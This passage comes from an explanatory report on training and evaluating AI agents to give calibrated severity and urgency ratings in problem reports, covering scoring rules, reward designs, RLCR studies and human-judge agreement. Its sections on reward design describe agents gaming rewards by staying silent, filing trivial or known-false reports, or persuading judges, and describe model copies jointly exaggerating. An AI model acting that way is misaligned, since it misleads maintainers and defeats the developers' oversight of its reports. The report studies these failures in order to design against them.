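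By contrast, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which hedging made people less confident in an AI's answers and less likely to accept them, but no more accurate. In another study it covers, information about the AI's confidence didn't improve people's decisions because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. This suggests that agents should take the most care with doubts the recipient is better able to resolve. For example, the manufacturer can test another heater, and a maintainer may know at once whether the web version shares the faulty code.

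### Will anyone read a hedged report?

The 4% figure doesn't show that a busy maintainer would ignore a report that begins "I'm not sure, maybe". In Rathi and colleagues' version of the task, people chose between relying on the AI's answer and saying they would rather look it up themselves. Wanting to check would be the right response to an uncertain claim in a problem report. The danger is that the recipient will neither trust the report nor check it, and the experiment didn't offer that choice.

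Nobody seems to have tested how often maintainers open the same report with and without hedges. Hedged reports may well get fewer replies, especially from people who have never dealt with the agent. The agent can reduce this risk by starting with what it is most sure of. "Release 3.8.2 crashes on the attached 12-byte file" gives the maintainer a reason to keep reading, and the doubt about the web version can come two sentences later. If the agent has nothing definite to put first, it may need to investigate further before reporting, unless the danger is immediate.

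Agents can also hedge too much. After 20 crashes in 20 runs, "the program appears to crash in some cases" is less accurate than "the program crashed in all 20 runs". The vaguer wording can lead the maintainer to repeat a test the agent has already run, and it makes the agent's real doubts harder to find. The agent should leave out "appears" and name the release and machine it used, so that it doesn't claim more than it saw.

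### One report, inflated and calibrated

Suppose an agent finds that a damaged invitation can crash a free calendar server. Both versions below describe the same invented fault.

| Part | Inflated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Critical remote takeover of calendar server" | "Damaged invitation crashes calendar server, release 5.2" |
| Rating | Critical (9.8) | Medium (6.5), with about a 25% chance of High or worse |
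| Observation | "The server fails catastrophically." | "The server stopped in 20 of 20 runs on a clean copy. An undamaged invitation caused no crash." |
| Inference | "Attackers can run any code they like." | "The code probably reads a date that isn't there. We put the chance that an attacker could run code at about 5%." |
| Preconditions | None mentioned | "The attacker needs an ordinary account on the server." |
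| Doubt | "Further impact may be possible." | "Invitations that arrive by email may reach the same code (about 20%). If they do, the attacker needs no account. Importing the attached file by email would show this." |
| Requested timing | "Patch within 24 hours." | "We know of no attacks as of 5 December 2026. Please check the email question this week. If email is safe, the fix can wait for your next regular release." |

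The inflated title describes something the agent never saw. The calibrated one describes the crash and names the release, so a maintainer can quickly tell whether the report is about current software.

The 9.8 score is for an attacker who needs no account and can read, change and disable everything. If the attacker needs an account and can only cause a crash, the CVSS 3.1 formula gives 6.5. The fault would be High if email reaches the same code (7.5) or if an attacker with an account could run code (8.8), and Critical if both were true. If these two possibilities are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95, or 24%, rounded to 25% in the report.

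The inflated version states its most serious inference as a fact, and "fails catastrophically" gives the maintainer nothing to compare with their own test. The calibrated version gives the number of runs and the result with an undamaged file. It presents the explanation of the crash as an inference, so "probably" applies only to the cause, not to whether the crash happened.

The account requirement gets its own line because readers are bad at noticing what a report leaves out. The stated doubt about email shows when that requirement would no longer apply and gives the maintainer a quick way to check. A general warning such as "Further impact may be possible" would do neither, because it is true of almost any fault.

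The agent has no basis for requesting a patch within 24 hours. In the calibrated version, it asks for a quick answer to the one question that could change the rating, and the answer determines how soon the fix is needed.

The same parts work for the heater:

| Part | Inflated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Deadly heater must come off sale" | "Scorch marks around heater plug, model and batch below" |
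| Rating | "Critical: this will kill someone" | "Reasonable worst case: loss of life in a house fire. Typical outcome: a ruined plug." |
| Observation | "The heater caught fire." | "One photograph shows scorch marks. The customer says the heater kept switching itself off and reports no flames." |
| Inference | "The cable is too thin." | "The plug probably overheated. There is roughly an even chance (50%) that the heater was at fault." |
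| Preconditions | None mentioned | "The customer ran it at full power for several hours, without an extension lead." |
| Doubt | "Other defects may exist." | "A loose wall socket could have left the same marks. Examining this plug and testing another heater from the batch would help to settle it." |
| Requested timing | "Recall every heater today." | "The customer has unplugged this heater. Others may be in use, so please check for similar complaints within two days." |

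The calibrated version here keeps the high severity because a fire could kill someone if the fault is real. The 50% already expresses the agent's doubt about the cause, so lowering the severity too would count that doubt twice. The agent should say that the 50% is a rough estimate based on one photograph and a customer's account. The number is still more useful to the safety desk than "may", because they can learn from it that the agent considers the wall socket as likely a cause as the heater.

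## How calibrated severity and urgency could be trained

The calibrated calendar report gave a 25% chance that the crash was High or worse. A developer can train an agent to give reliable probabilities like this by comparing its forecasts with the verdicts on its reports, but the result depends heavily on how the developer turns that comparison into a reward.

### Scoring rules that make honesty pay

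A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by stating what they actually believe. The Brier score is the simplest example. For a claim that turns out true (1) or false (0),

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

Suppose an agent is 70% sure that a flaw is real. If it says 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 90% raises this to 0.25, and saying 100% raises it to 0.30. Understating its confidence by saying 50% also raises the penalty to 0.25.

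Some rewards that look sensible aren't proper. Suppose an agent's reward is its stated confidence when it is right and minus that amount when it is wrong. If it has a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.4 times its stated confidence, so it does best by claiming certainty.

### The penalty for ordered levels

*Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes the ranked probability score from earlier as the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities. With four levels, these are the probabilities that the verdict is Low, that it is Medium or lower, and that it is High or lower. The earlier examples averaged the three penalties. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) adds them up instead, as do the figures below. Adding makes every score three times as large but doesn't change which forecast is best.

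Suppose the agent believes the probability of Low is 0.2, Medium 0.4, High 0.3 and Critical 0.1. Its answers to the three questions are then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. If it puts all the probability on High, its answers become 0, 0 and 1.

| Verdict | Agent's belief | Penalty for the honest forecast | Penalty for everything on High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.81 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.21 | 1 |
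| High | 0.3 | 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.41 | 0 |
| Critical | 0.1 | 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.9² = 1.21 | 1 |

Weighting each penalty by the agent's belief gives the expected penalties:

honest forecast: 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.21 + 0.3 × 0.41 + 0.1 × 1.21 = 0.49

everything on High: 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.90

Exaggerating therefore nearly doubles the expected penalty. On a single report, the exaggerated forecast can still score better than the honest one, because it gets a perfect 0 whenever the verdict is High. The honest forecast scores better only on average, so training needs many verdicts.

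*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against using the ranked score, which gives credit for near misses, for football forecasts. It also points out that proper scores often rank the same two imperfect forecasts differently. Credit for near misses seems easier to defend for severity, since a maintainer who expected High and found Medium has lost less time than one who expected Critical and found Low.

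### The training loop

One round of training could go like this:

1. The agent receives a suspected problem and investigates it by reading the code and documentation and running tests.
2. It writes a report with a probability for each severity level, including a level for problems that pose no danger.
3. The developer stores the forecast so that nobody can change it later.
4. A recipient or outside expert gives a verdict.
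5. The developer computes the penalty and adjusts the model so that the choices behind low penalties become more likely.

For the last step, developers often have the model attempt the same problem several times and compare the attempts. If one attempt gave the honest forecast above, another put all its probability on High, and the verdict was Medium, the first would get a penalty of 0.21 and the second a penalty of 1. Training would then favour whatever the first attempt did differently, such as checking whether the attacker needs an account.

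To train a model, the developer can use old reports whose verdicts are already known, provided the model hasn't seen those verdicts, and shouldn't send a volunteer five versions of a report. The supply of old reports is limited, though. *Narratives Mislead* has only a few thousand bounty reports, and outside firms have reviewed only a few thousand Claude findings, whereas one well-known calibration experiment used 20,000 questions.

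Parts of the loop don't need reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that this method suits cases where the developer sees only the outcome of the action taken. A verdict of Medium shows the right answer whatever the agent forecast, so the developer can train the forecast directly on the scoring rule, which reaches the same optimum with less noise. Reinforcement learning is still useful for the investigation, because nobody knows what the agent would have found with a different test.

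### Late, missing and biased verdicts

It may take months to learn whether a forecast of when attackers will start using a flaw was right. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) extends the ranked score to events that haven't happened yet, which suits such forecasts. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10% within 30 days and 28% within 90 days, and on day 30 there has been no attack. The chance of one in the remaining 60 days is then (0.28 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 20%. The developer can score the 90-day forecast on day 30 by counting the flaw as 20% attacked and 80% not attacked. The score remains proper only if that 20% is correct, so a developer who takes it from the agent's own forecast may reinforce the agent's mistakes.

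The large study of bug reports found that many reports never get a verdict. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) handles a similar problem in peer review by rewarding reviewers for how closely their ratings match other reviewers' ratings. This could work for a panel of independent experts, but it would be risky with several copies of one model, because they could all exaggerate in the same way and still earn the full reward.

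The missing verdicts aren't random either. If an agent sends only the findings it rates High or Critical, the rest get no verdicts, so training never corrects the agent for rating a serious flaw Low. The developer can pay experts to judge a random sample of the unsent findings. If they judge one in twenty, each of their verdicts should count twenty times in training.

Training on even a complete set of verdicts can miscalibrate the agent, because a proper scoring rule rewards it for predicting the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. If a manufacturer that fears recalls marks every fault one level down, the agent earns the lowest penalty by doing the same. Some recipients or reporters might also skew the agent's training deliberately. The software company Elastic uses AI to sort incoming security reports, and its *Agents vs. agents* lists the threat of reports crafted to shift the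 system's judgement over time. One of Elastic's defences is that outcomes don't yet update the system's rules automatically. A developer who wants the agent to learn from verdicts gives up that protection, and should at least compare each recipient's verdicts with an outside expert's before using them.

### How an agent could game the reward

If training penalizes an agent for each report but not for silence, the agent does best by filing nothing. If the developer instead scores the agent on its average penalty per report, the agent can improve its score by filing only the obvious cases.

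Suppose the developer tries to fix this by rewarding the agent for beating a simple forecast, such as the overall shares of verdicts in the invented record of 200 reports. That forecast has an average penalty of 0.50. An honest agent can now expect to gain something from every report, so it no longer has a reason to stay silent. But a report that is certainly Low earns about 0.50, while the honest forecast above earns only 0.04. The agent would learn to send maintainers many trivial reports.

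It seems better to train rating separately from the decision to file a report, with a different reward for each. The developer assigns the problems to rate, so the agent can't choose easy ones. The reward for filing includes a penalty for taking up the recipient's time.

An agent may learn to always choose the middle label mainly when it gives a single label and its reward falls with distance from the correct one. Suppose it believes there is a 45% chance that a flaw exposes no data, a 10% chance that it exposes a little, and a 45% chance that it exposes a lot. "A little" is the least likely answer, but it has the smallest expected error, 0.9 steps against 1.0 for either extreme. The ranked score removes this incentive by letting the agent report both possibilities. An agent can still report how often each label is correct overall without investigating the flaw, and may well do so if the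 developer also penalizes it for using computing time.

The agent can also make the verdict match its rating by persuading the people who judge severity, instead of by rating more accurately. Verdicts from people who haven't seen the agent's rating are safer to train on.

### Reinforcement learning that rewards calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a reward for both correct answers and calibrated confidence, which they call RLCR. The model answers a question, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q. Its reward is

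reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 70% confident earns 0.91 if it is right and −0.49 if it is wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The comparison model was trained only on whether its answers were correct.

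| | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar questions | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on similar questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other question sets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on the other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. RLCR nearly eliminated this gap on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting the comparison model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward.

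The remaining error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is large. An agent trained on software reports could be similarly unreliable about heaters, even if its software forecasts were excellent.

With RLCR's reward, a calibrated model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward. If the reward contained only the calibration part, the model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

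Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models do learn this trick. When they doubled the weight on calibration, the expected reward became 2p² − p, where p is the chance of being right, so it was negative whenever p was below 50%. A small Qwen model then gave up selectively on questions like those in the RLCR experiment. Compared with training on correctness alone, its accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. It got almost no answers right on one set of maths problems, though the same reward did little damage on two other sets. Some of its answers were just "Unknown" with confidence 0. With RLCR's original weighting, accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained on correctness alone in most tests.

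An agent that files reports could similarly earn a perfect calibration score by submitting claims it knows are false and marking each as 0% likely.

Tan and colleagues also found that proper rewards can differ in whether they punish slight overconfidence or slight underconfidence more. Models trained on those that punish overconfidence more tended to be less overconfident. A developer worried about inflated ratings could choose one of these rewards, though it might make the agent too hesitant about real emergencies.

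*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence that a model expresses while it is still reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on RLCR to train models to reason about a distribution of answers, which is closer to what a four-level severity forecast requires. These experiments reward models for their answers to questions rather than for their ratings of reported problems.

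### Training severity and urgency directly

Some researchers have trained models to judge severity, but not to give calibrated probabilities. Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, collected 6,446 vulnerability reports from 1,986 projects and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer one CVSS question at a time. They first trained it to imitate written explanations of the official answers, then trained it with a reward that was lower the further its answer was from the official one.

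They trained on older reports and tested on newer ones. The practice stage raised the F1 score for overall severity from 0.617 to 0.672. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flaws at each level that a model finds with how often its labels are right. It doesn't show whether the remaining errors overstated or understated severity. The reward also has the weakness described above, because a model that gives similar odds to "none" and "high" earns the most by answering "low".

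The official answers were sometimes doubtful as well. Eight security practitioners reviewed 320 of the model's answers, 36 of which differed from the official ones. In 18 of those 36, there wasn't enough public information to determine the answer, or the official answer may have been inappropriate. Training a model more heavily on such labels would also teach it the database's mistakes.

*VulStamp* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to rate the severity of flaws from source code. It raised F1 to 37.1%, from 30.5% for the best earlier method. The reward adds the model's confidence when the rating is right and subtracts it when the rating is wrong, with more weight on high-risk flaws. As in the earlier example, this encourages certainty whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. The reward was only a small part of the training, so it may not have distorted the probabilities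 much, but the paper reports no measure of calibration.

The closest work on urgency is in hospitals. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) describes training a Qwen model on the urgency levels that nurses gave emergency patients, and counts ratings that are too urgent separately from those that are not urgent enough. Problem reports would benefit from the same separation. According to *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of language models in emergency departments, most studies treat urgency levels as unordered categories, so mistaking the most urgent level for the least urgent counts as no worse than being off by one level.

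Nobody seems to have combined the pieces by training an agent to investigate a problem and state probabilities for its severity, then using a proper scoring rule to score those probabilities against independent verdicts.

### Why preference training may push the other way

Developers commonly train models on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters like confident answers, the main model will learn to sound confident.

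*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one because the confident answer seems more complete. The paper is philosophical and relies on earlier studies, so it offers an explanation but no new measurements.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models identical answers with randomly assigned confidence scores. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. Language models also stated high confidence more often after preference training than before it.

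Later reward models show a related bias. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), all the models tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly over one that expressed uncertainty. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer dropped by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed uncertainty. A correction to the reward models reduced the bias significantly.

These experiments didn't involve severity ratings, but the same thing could easily happen with them. A rater who can't check the code may find "Critical: attackers can take over the server" more impressive than "Medium, with a 25% chance of High or worse". The main model would then learn to inflate severity even though nobody asked it to.

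Better reward models help with calibration. Leng and colleagues retrained their reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on poor ones. On a set of school maths problems, this cut a Llama model's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary preference training, and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used graded judgements instead of wins and losses, which reduced a reward model's errors from 433 to 282. The average size of those errors fell by 87%, although part of that drop may reflect a narrower scale of scores.

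Leng and colleagues also tried removing the stated confidence before the reward model scores the answer, then adjusting the reward based on that confidence. Something similar would suit problem reports. Raters could judge whether the text is clear with the severity rating hidden, and the developer could score the rating only against the verdict.

### Cheaper ways to improve ratings

A developer without thousands of verdicts can still improve an agent's ratings.

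#### Answering the CVSS questions one at a time

An agent can answer each CVSS question separately and let a calculator produce the score. This makes disagreements easier to find, because a maintainer can dispute the answer "no account needed" without rejecting the whole rating. It also prevents arithmetic mistakes. In *Narratives Mislead*, two models rated a flaw 9.8 when their own answers implied 10.0.

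Having a model work through a set of questions does little to improve its judgement. Asking GPT-4o to do this before scoring raised its accuracy from 48.75% to 49.58%, or two more reports out of 240. Pan and colleagues asked three models without special training one question at a time and found them worse at judging overall severity than an older, specially trained classifier.

Relevant examples help more on questions with unusual conventions. One common web flaw lets an attacker store a script on a website, and the script then runs in visitors' browsers. CVSS always counts this as reaching beyond the vulnerable component. The best of the three models classified it correctly in 11 of 72 cases, and in 59 when given similar examples.

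#### A second model that challenges the preconditions

In Elastic's system, a second model scores each report before it receives the first model's rating. The system's checks cover who the realistic attacker is, whether that person already has equivalent access, and whether the attack needs an unusual configuration. Such checks might have revealed the preconditions missing from Claude's report on Temporal.

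According to Elastic, the second model caught inflated scores, overlooked rules or excessive trust in the reporter's rating in about 15% of cases. Elastic doesn't say how many mistakes the model missed. Both models are versions of Claude with different instructions, so they may share some wrong assumptions. A person still makes the final decision.

Elastic also compared the system's recommendations with past human decisions and added a rule for each pattern of error. After five rounds on a sample of 300 reports, accuracy had risen from 75% to 84%. This accuracy concerns whether reports deserved acceptance, not how severe they were, and repeated tuning on one sample can inflate it. When Elastic tried the full archive of more than 3,300 reports, it found problems in whole categories that had not shown up in the sample.

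#### Correcting labels from past verdicts

The cheapest method leaves the agent alone and changes what its labels say. The next time the agent in the invented record of 200 reports chooses High, software can replace the label with the shares of verdicts on its 80 earlier High reports:

Low 20%, Medium 47.5%, High 27.5%, Critical 5%

The report would then say "most likely Medium, with about a one in three chance of High or worse". Doing this for all four labels gives the following average penalties on the ranked score:

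| Forecast | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| The agent's labels, taken as certain | 0.73 |
| The same overall shares for every report | 0.50 |
| Each label replaced by its past verdicts | 0.38 |

Taken literally, the agent's labels are worse than no labels, but after correction they are clearly better. The labels therefore contained useful information about severity but were poorly calibrated. The 0.38 makes the corrected labels look slightly better than they are, because it was calculated on the same reports used to derive the correction.

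None of the agent's 30 Low reports turned out to be Critical, but 30 reports are too few to show that the chance is zero. One remedy is to add ten imaginary reports with the overall mix of verdicts, which is 7.5% Critical. The estimate becomes 0.75 / 40, or about 2%.

A correction also has to match the agent's working conditions, so it needs updating when the mix of problems changes or the developer changes the model. One study that Ullah and colleagues reviewed found that models' severity judgements shift with the other reports in the batch, so a correction based on reports rated one at a time may not fit an agent that rates fifty together.

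This correction also can't be used to identify which High reports deserve the label, because it treats them all alike. A separate model trained to predict whether each answer is right can do better. In the RLCR experiment, the best such predictor had a calibration error of 0.07 on familiar questions, close to RLCR's 0.03, but 0.24 on the other sets.

For most developers, it makes sense to have the agent answer the CVSS questions first, then challenge its preconditions, and correct the labels last. Changing either earlier step changes what a High label means, so the old correction becomes unreliable.

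### Rewards for urgency

A reward for urgency can charge the agent for the cost of delay. Recall the file server where a takeover would cost $200,000 and an emergency fix costs $5,000. If the agent raises the alarm, it pays $5,000, assuming the fix prevents any attack. If it stays silent, it pays $200,000 if an attack follows within two weeks and nothing otherwise. The alarm is worthwhile when the chance of an attack exceeds

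cost of an alarm / cost of a missed attack = 5,000 / 200,000 = 2.5%

This threshold lies between Monday's 0.7% chance of an attack and Thursday's 35%. But small mistakes in the reward move it a long way:

| Reward | The agent learns to raise the alarm above |
|---|---|
| Both costs charged correctly | 2.5% |
| No charge for alarms | 0% |
| Missed attacks charged at a worst case of $10 million | 0.05% |
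| An extra $20,000 charge whenever no attack follows an alarm | 12.5% |
| Correct charges, but the developer hears of only one missed attack in ten | 25% |

If training doesn't penalize alarms, or penalizes every missed attack as if it were the worst imaginable, the agent learns to sound the alarm on Monday. Takáts found the first of these errors in the rules for banks. A developer also makes it by counting only the user's losses, because the agent then gets no penalty for the recipient's overtime.

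The last two rewards would train the agent to stay silent even at a 10% chance of attack, when waiting would cost $20,000 on average. The extra charge for false alarms would also punish successful ones, because an alarm that prevents an attack looks exactly like a false alarm. The developer should judge an alarm by what people knew when the agent raised it. To find missed attacks, the developer can investigate a random sample of cases where the agent stayed silent and give them extra weight.

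Tan and colleagues describe a general version of this reward as a quiz. A right answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. A mistake loses 9 points at a threshold of 90% and about 0.03 at 2.5%. If the developer adds up the rewards over a range of thresholds, they get a score for stated probabilities that doesn't depend on any one recipient's threshold.

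This suggests training the agent to forecast when harm will occur and letting the recipient set the alarm threshold. The forecast could use ordered periods, such as "within 3 days", "4 to 14 days", "15 to 60 days" and "later or never", and the ranked score would apply unchanged. For a software flaw, the developer can check whether attackers have used it against anyone, since one company's repair doesn't stop attacks elsewhere.

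Outside software, fixing a problem often prevents anyone from learning how much harm it would have done. If a manufacturer recalls heaters after two days, nobody learns whether one would have caught fire on the tenth. The developer could treat the outcome as unknown from the day of the recall, but manufacturers probably recall the most dangerous products fastest, so the remaining cases would make waiting look safer than it is. Gas leaks may be easier to learn from. If engineers visit every reported smell, they soon learn whether there was a leak, and the developer can use their findings to train the agent to estimate the probability of one. The developer would still have to estimate the harm from a delayed visit using records of past accidents.

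## How to check an agent's ratings against human judges

One way to check whether an agent's severity ratings match those of informed people is to have experts rate the same problems and count the matches. The count means little without knowing how often two experts would match, because experts often disagree with each other and even with their own earlier ratings.

### How far human raters agree

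In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score short descriptions of software problems. Each person scored four problems from a set of six ordinary vulnerabilities and two missing safeguards, such as a web server that reveals its version number.

About 70% of the raters said an attacker could exploit a flaw in Google Chrome over the network, while 30% said the attack was local to the machine. On scope, meaning whether the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component, they split roughly 60 to 40 on every flaw the researchers examined. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how often raters gave the answer in the official guidance. Raters who consulted the CVSS documents while scoring did better,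 but about 30% of raters had never read them.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same problems again. The 68% mentioned earlier is the share who gave at least one of the two a different severity level. Because each person had two chances to change, the rate per rating was lower. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, 27 of them upwards and 24 downwards. The researchers had also chosen difficult problems for the second round: two flaws that had divided people the first time, and the two missing safeguards, which some participants thought CVSS shouldn't score at all. An ordinary mix of flaws would probably produce fewer changes. Still, a single rating from one person is an unreliable standard for judging an agent.

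Professional scorers disagree too. Software makers and other organisations that publish CVEs often score them, and for years NVD's analysts scored the same flaws again. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) found that the two scores differed for 61% of the 43,997 flaws it analysed in detail.

The researchers asked NVD and six of the other organisations why their scores differed. Some differences were justified. For example, a company that ships Linux with an extra protection switched on can rightly give a flaw a lower score than the original project does. In other cases, NVD's analysts lacked facts that the software maker had.

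Zhang and colleagues report that agreement has improved since 2025, but they count a flaw as an agreement whenever NVD didn't score it. Such flaws are becoming more common. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April NVD would no longer routinely add its own score when the submitter had already supplied one. Developers who relied on NVD for a second opinion will increasingly have to find their own judges.

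### What NVD's percentages measure

NVD grades the organisations that submit scores. For CVSS 3.1, it takes the last 40 flaws an organisation scored, compares the eight answers behind each score with its own analysts' answers, and publishes the percentage that match. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Apache Software Foundation as of 06/02/2026* (2026) reports that 256 of the 320 answers match, or 80%.

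This doesn't mean that the two sides agreed on the severity of 80% of the flaws. All eight answers matched for only six of the 40. Some of the differences are too small to change the level, though. Putting both sets of answers through the CVSS formula gives these levels for the first 39 flaws on the list:

| Apache's level | NVD's level: Low | Medium | High | Critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
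| Low | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Medium | 0 | 13 | 6 | 1 | 20 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | 14 | 18 | 7 | 39 |

The levels match for 24 flaws (62%), and NVD's is higher for 14 of the other 15. The main reason is probably that the analysts tend to assume the worst when details are missing. They typically write notes such as "No limiting factors for availability listed". The same habit appears in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/14/2026* (2026), where 76% of the answers match. In several cases the analyst changed a local attack to a network attack because information was missing.

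### Weighted kappa, worked through

A match rate of 62% is hard to judge by itself, because two people who mostly say Medium and High will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose somebody wrote NVD's 39 levels on cards, shuffled them and dealt one to each flaw. The cards would match Apache's levels 37% of the time. Simple kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the real ratings cover:

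simple kappa = (0.62 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.39

It treats a gap of one level and a gap of three as equally bad. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which appeared earlier with the invented record of 200 reports, squares the size of each gap instead. In the Apache table, 13 flaws are one level apart and two are two levels apart, so the squares add up to 13 + 2 × 4 = 21, or 0.54 per flaw. With shuffled cards the average would be 1.11:

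weighted kappa = 1 − 0.54 / 1.11 = 0.51

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa is often higher than simple kappa because most disagreements are small. In *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale*, a study of hospital nurses, the same ratings gave a simple kappa of 0.63 and a weighted kappa of 0.77. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objected that weighted kappa gives too little weight to one-level disagreements, which are the ones that matter when very few patients are at the extremes. A developer should therefore publish the whole table so that anyone can calculate either figure.

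### The limit that human disagreement sets

If two judges each pick the right level 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on about two-thirds of reports. An agent that was always right would match either judge only 80% of the time, and the judge's mistakes on the other 20% would look like the agent's. An agent could match one of these judges 95% of the time only if it was copying that judge's mistakes or the judge was copying the agent.

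The useful comparison is between the agent's agreement with the judges and the judges' agreement with each other on the same reports. Once the two are equal, researchers can't use the study to distinguish the agent from another expert, and more agreement isn't necessarily an improvement. Claude's weighted kappa with outside firms (0.73) is higher than Apache's with NVD (0.51), but this doesn't show that Claude rates flaws better than Apache does. The firms reproduced the problems and may have seen Claude's rating first, whereas NVD's analysts worked from public information.

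Better instructions can raise the limit. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for AI agents, eight raters practised on two examples and then rated threats using the same scoring rules. Pairs of raters agreed on the severity level 92% of the time. The researchers had already written up the threats in a common format, which probably made them easier to rate than a stranger's bug report.

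Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. A 2019 flaw in runC, a tool for running containers, let an attacker break out of the container and take over the machine. NVD, Red Hat and the Linux distributor Canonical all rated the attack as requiring no special privileges. Two analysts who had carried it out told Zhang and colleagues that it required administrator rights inside the container.

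### Designing a sound study

Suppose an agent has produced 2,000 findings and rated 600 of them High or Critical and 1,400 Medium or Low. The developer can have human judges review only 400. The sample has to include findings from the lower group, or the judges will miss every serious problem that the agent rated Medium or Low.

The developer draws 200 findings at random from each group. The judges lower 80 of the first 200 to Medium or Low and raise 14 of the second 200 to High or Critical. Each finding in the first sample represents three findings and each in the second represents seven, so the developer estimates that the agent over-rated 240 of all 2,000 findings and under-rated 98, a ratio of just under two and a half to one. Comparing the raw counts of 80 and 14 would wrongly suggest a ratio of nearly six to one.

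The findings should also be newer than the model's training data. Ullah and colleagues warn that a random split of flaws from one period can't show how well a model will do on future flaws, partly because the model may have seen the published answers.

Judges shouldn't see the agent's rating before giving their own, because there is some evidence that scorers follow each other. After adjusting for other factors, Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of a disagreement with NVD were about eight times as high when the outside organisation published its score first as when NVD did. The effect was much smaller for software makers and researchers, and the publication order wasn't random, so copying is only one possible explanation.

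The judge should rate the problem from the code, the documentation and the reproduction before reading the agent's argument. Deleting the word "High" from the report isn't enough, because a sentence saying that attackers can take over the server can still suggest the agent's rating. After writing down a rating, the judge can read the argument and revise the rating if they want to. The study should keep both ratings, because a revision may mean that the agent found something the judge had missed, or only that its argument was persuasive.

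Each finding needs more than one judge. On a yes-or-no question such as "High or worse?", the majority of three judges is right about 90% of the time if each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A hospital study of language models, *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, needed fewer ratings per case. Two experienced physicians independently rated 50 randomly chosen cases without seeing the nurse's or the models' ratings, and a third physician settled any differences. Fifty cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but the method would be easy to apply to problem reports.

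The judges also need to know how people use the product. Wunder and colleagues received 67 comments that there was too little context to rate the damage, but only three that there was too little to rate whether a victim has to take part. A description of a typical installation and its common variations would help. For the heater, the description would include how long people run it and what they plug it into.

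Judges will still be unable to settle the severity of some findings. Say they review 300 High ratings, uphold 210, lower 60 and can't settle 30. The agent over-rated 22% of the settled cases, but could have over-rated anywhere from 20% to 30% of all 300. The developer should report the 30 separately, because dropping them or counting them as upheld would hide that range.

### How many reports to check

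Suppose a developer states that no more than 10% of its agent's High labels are too high, and a sceptic wants a test that would expose a true rate of 20%. The number of High reports to judge is roughly

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the stated rate and p₁ is the rate the test should detect. The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting a true statement at about 5%, and the 1.282 gives about a 90% chance of catching a false one. With 0.10 and 0.20,

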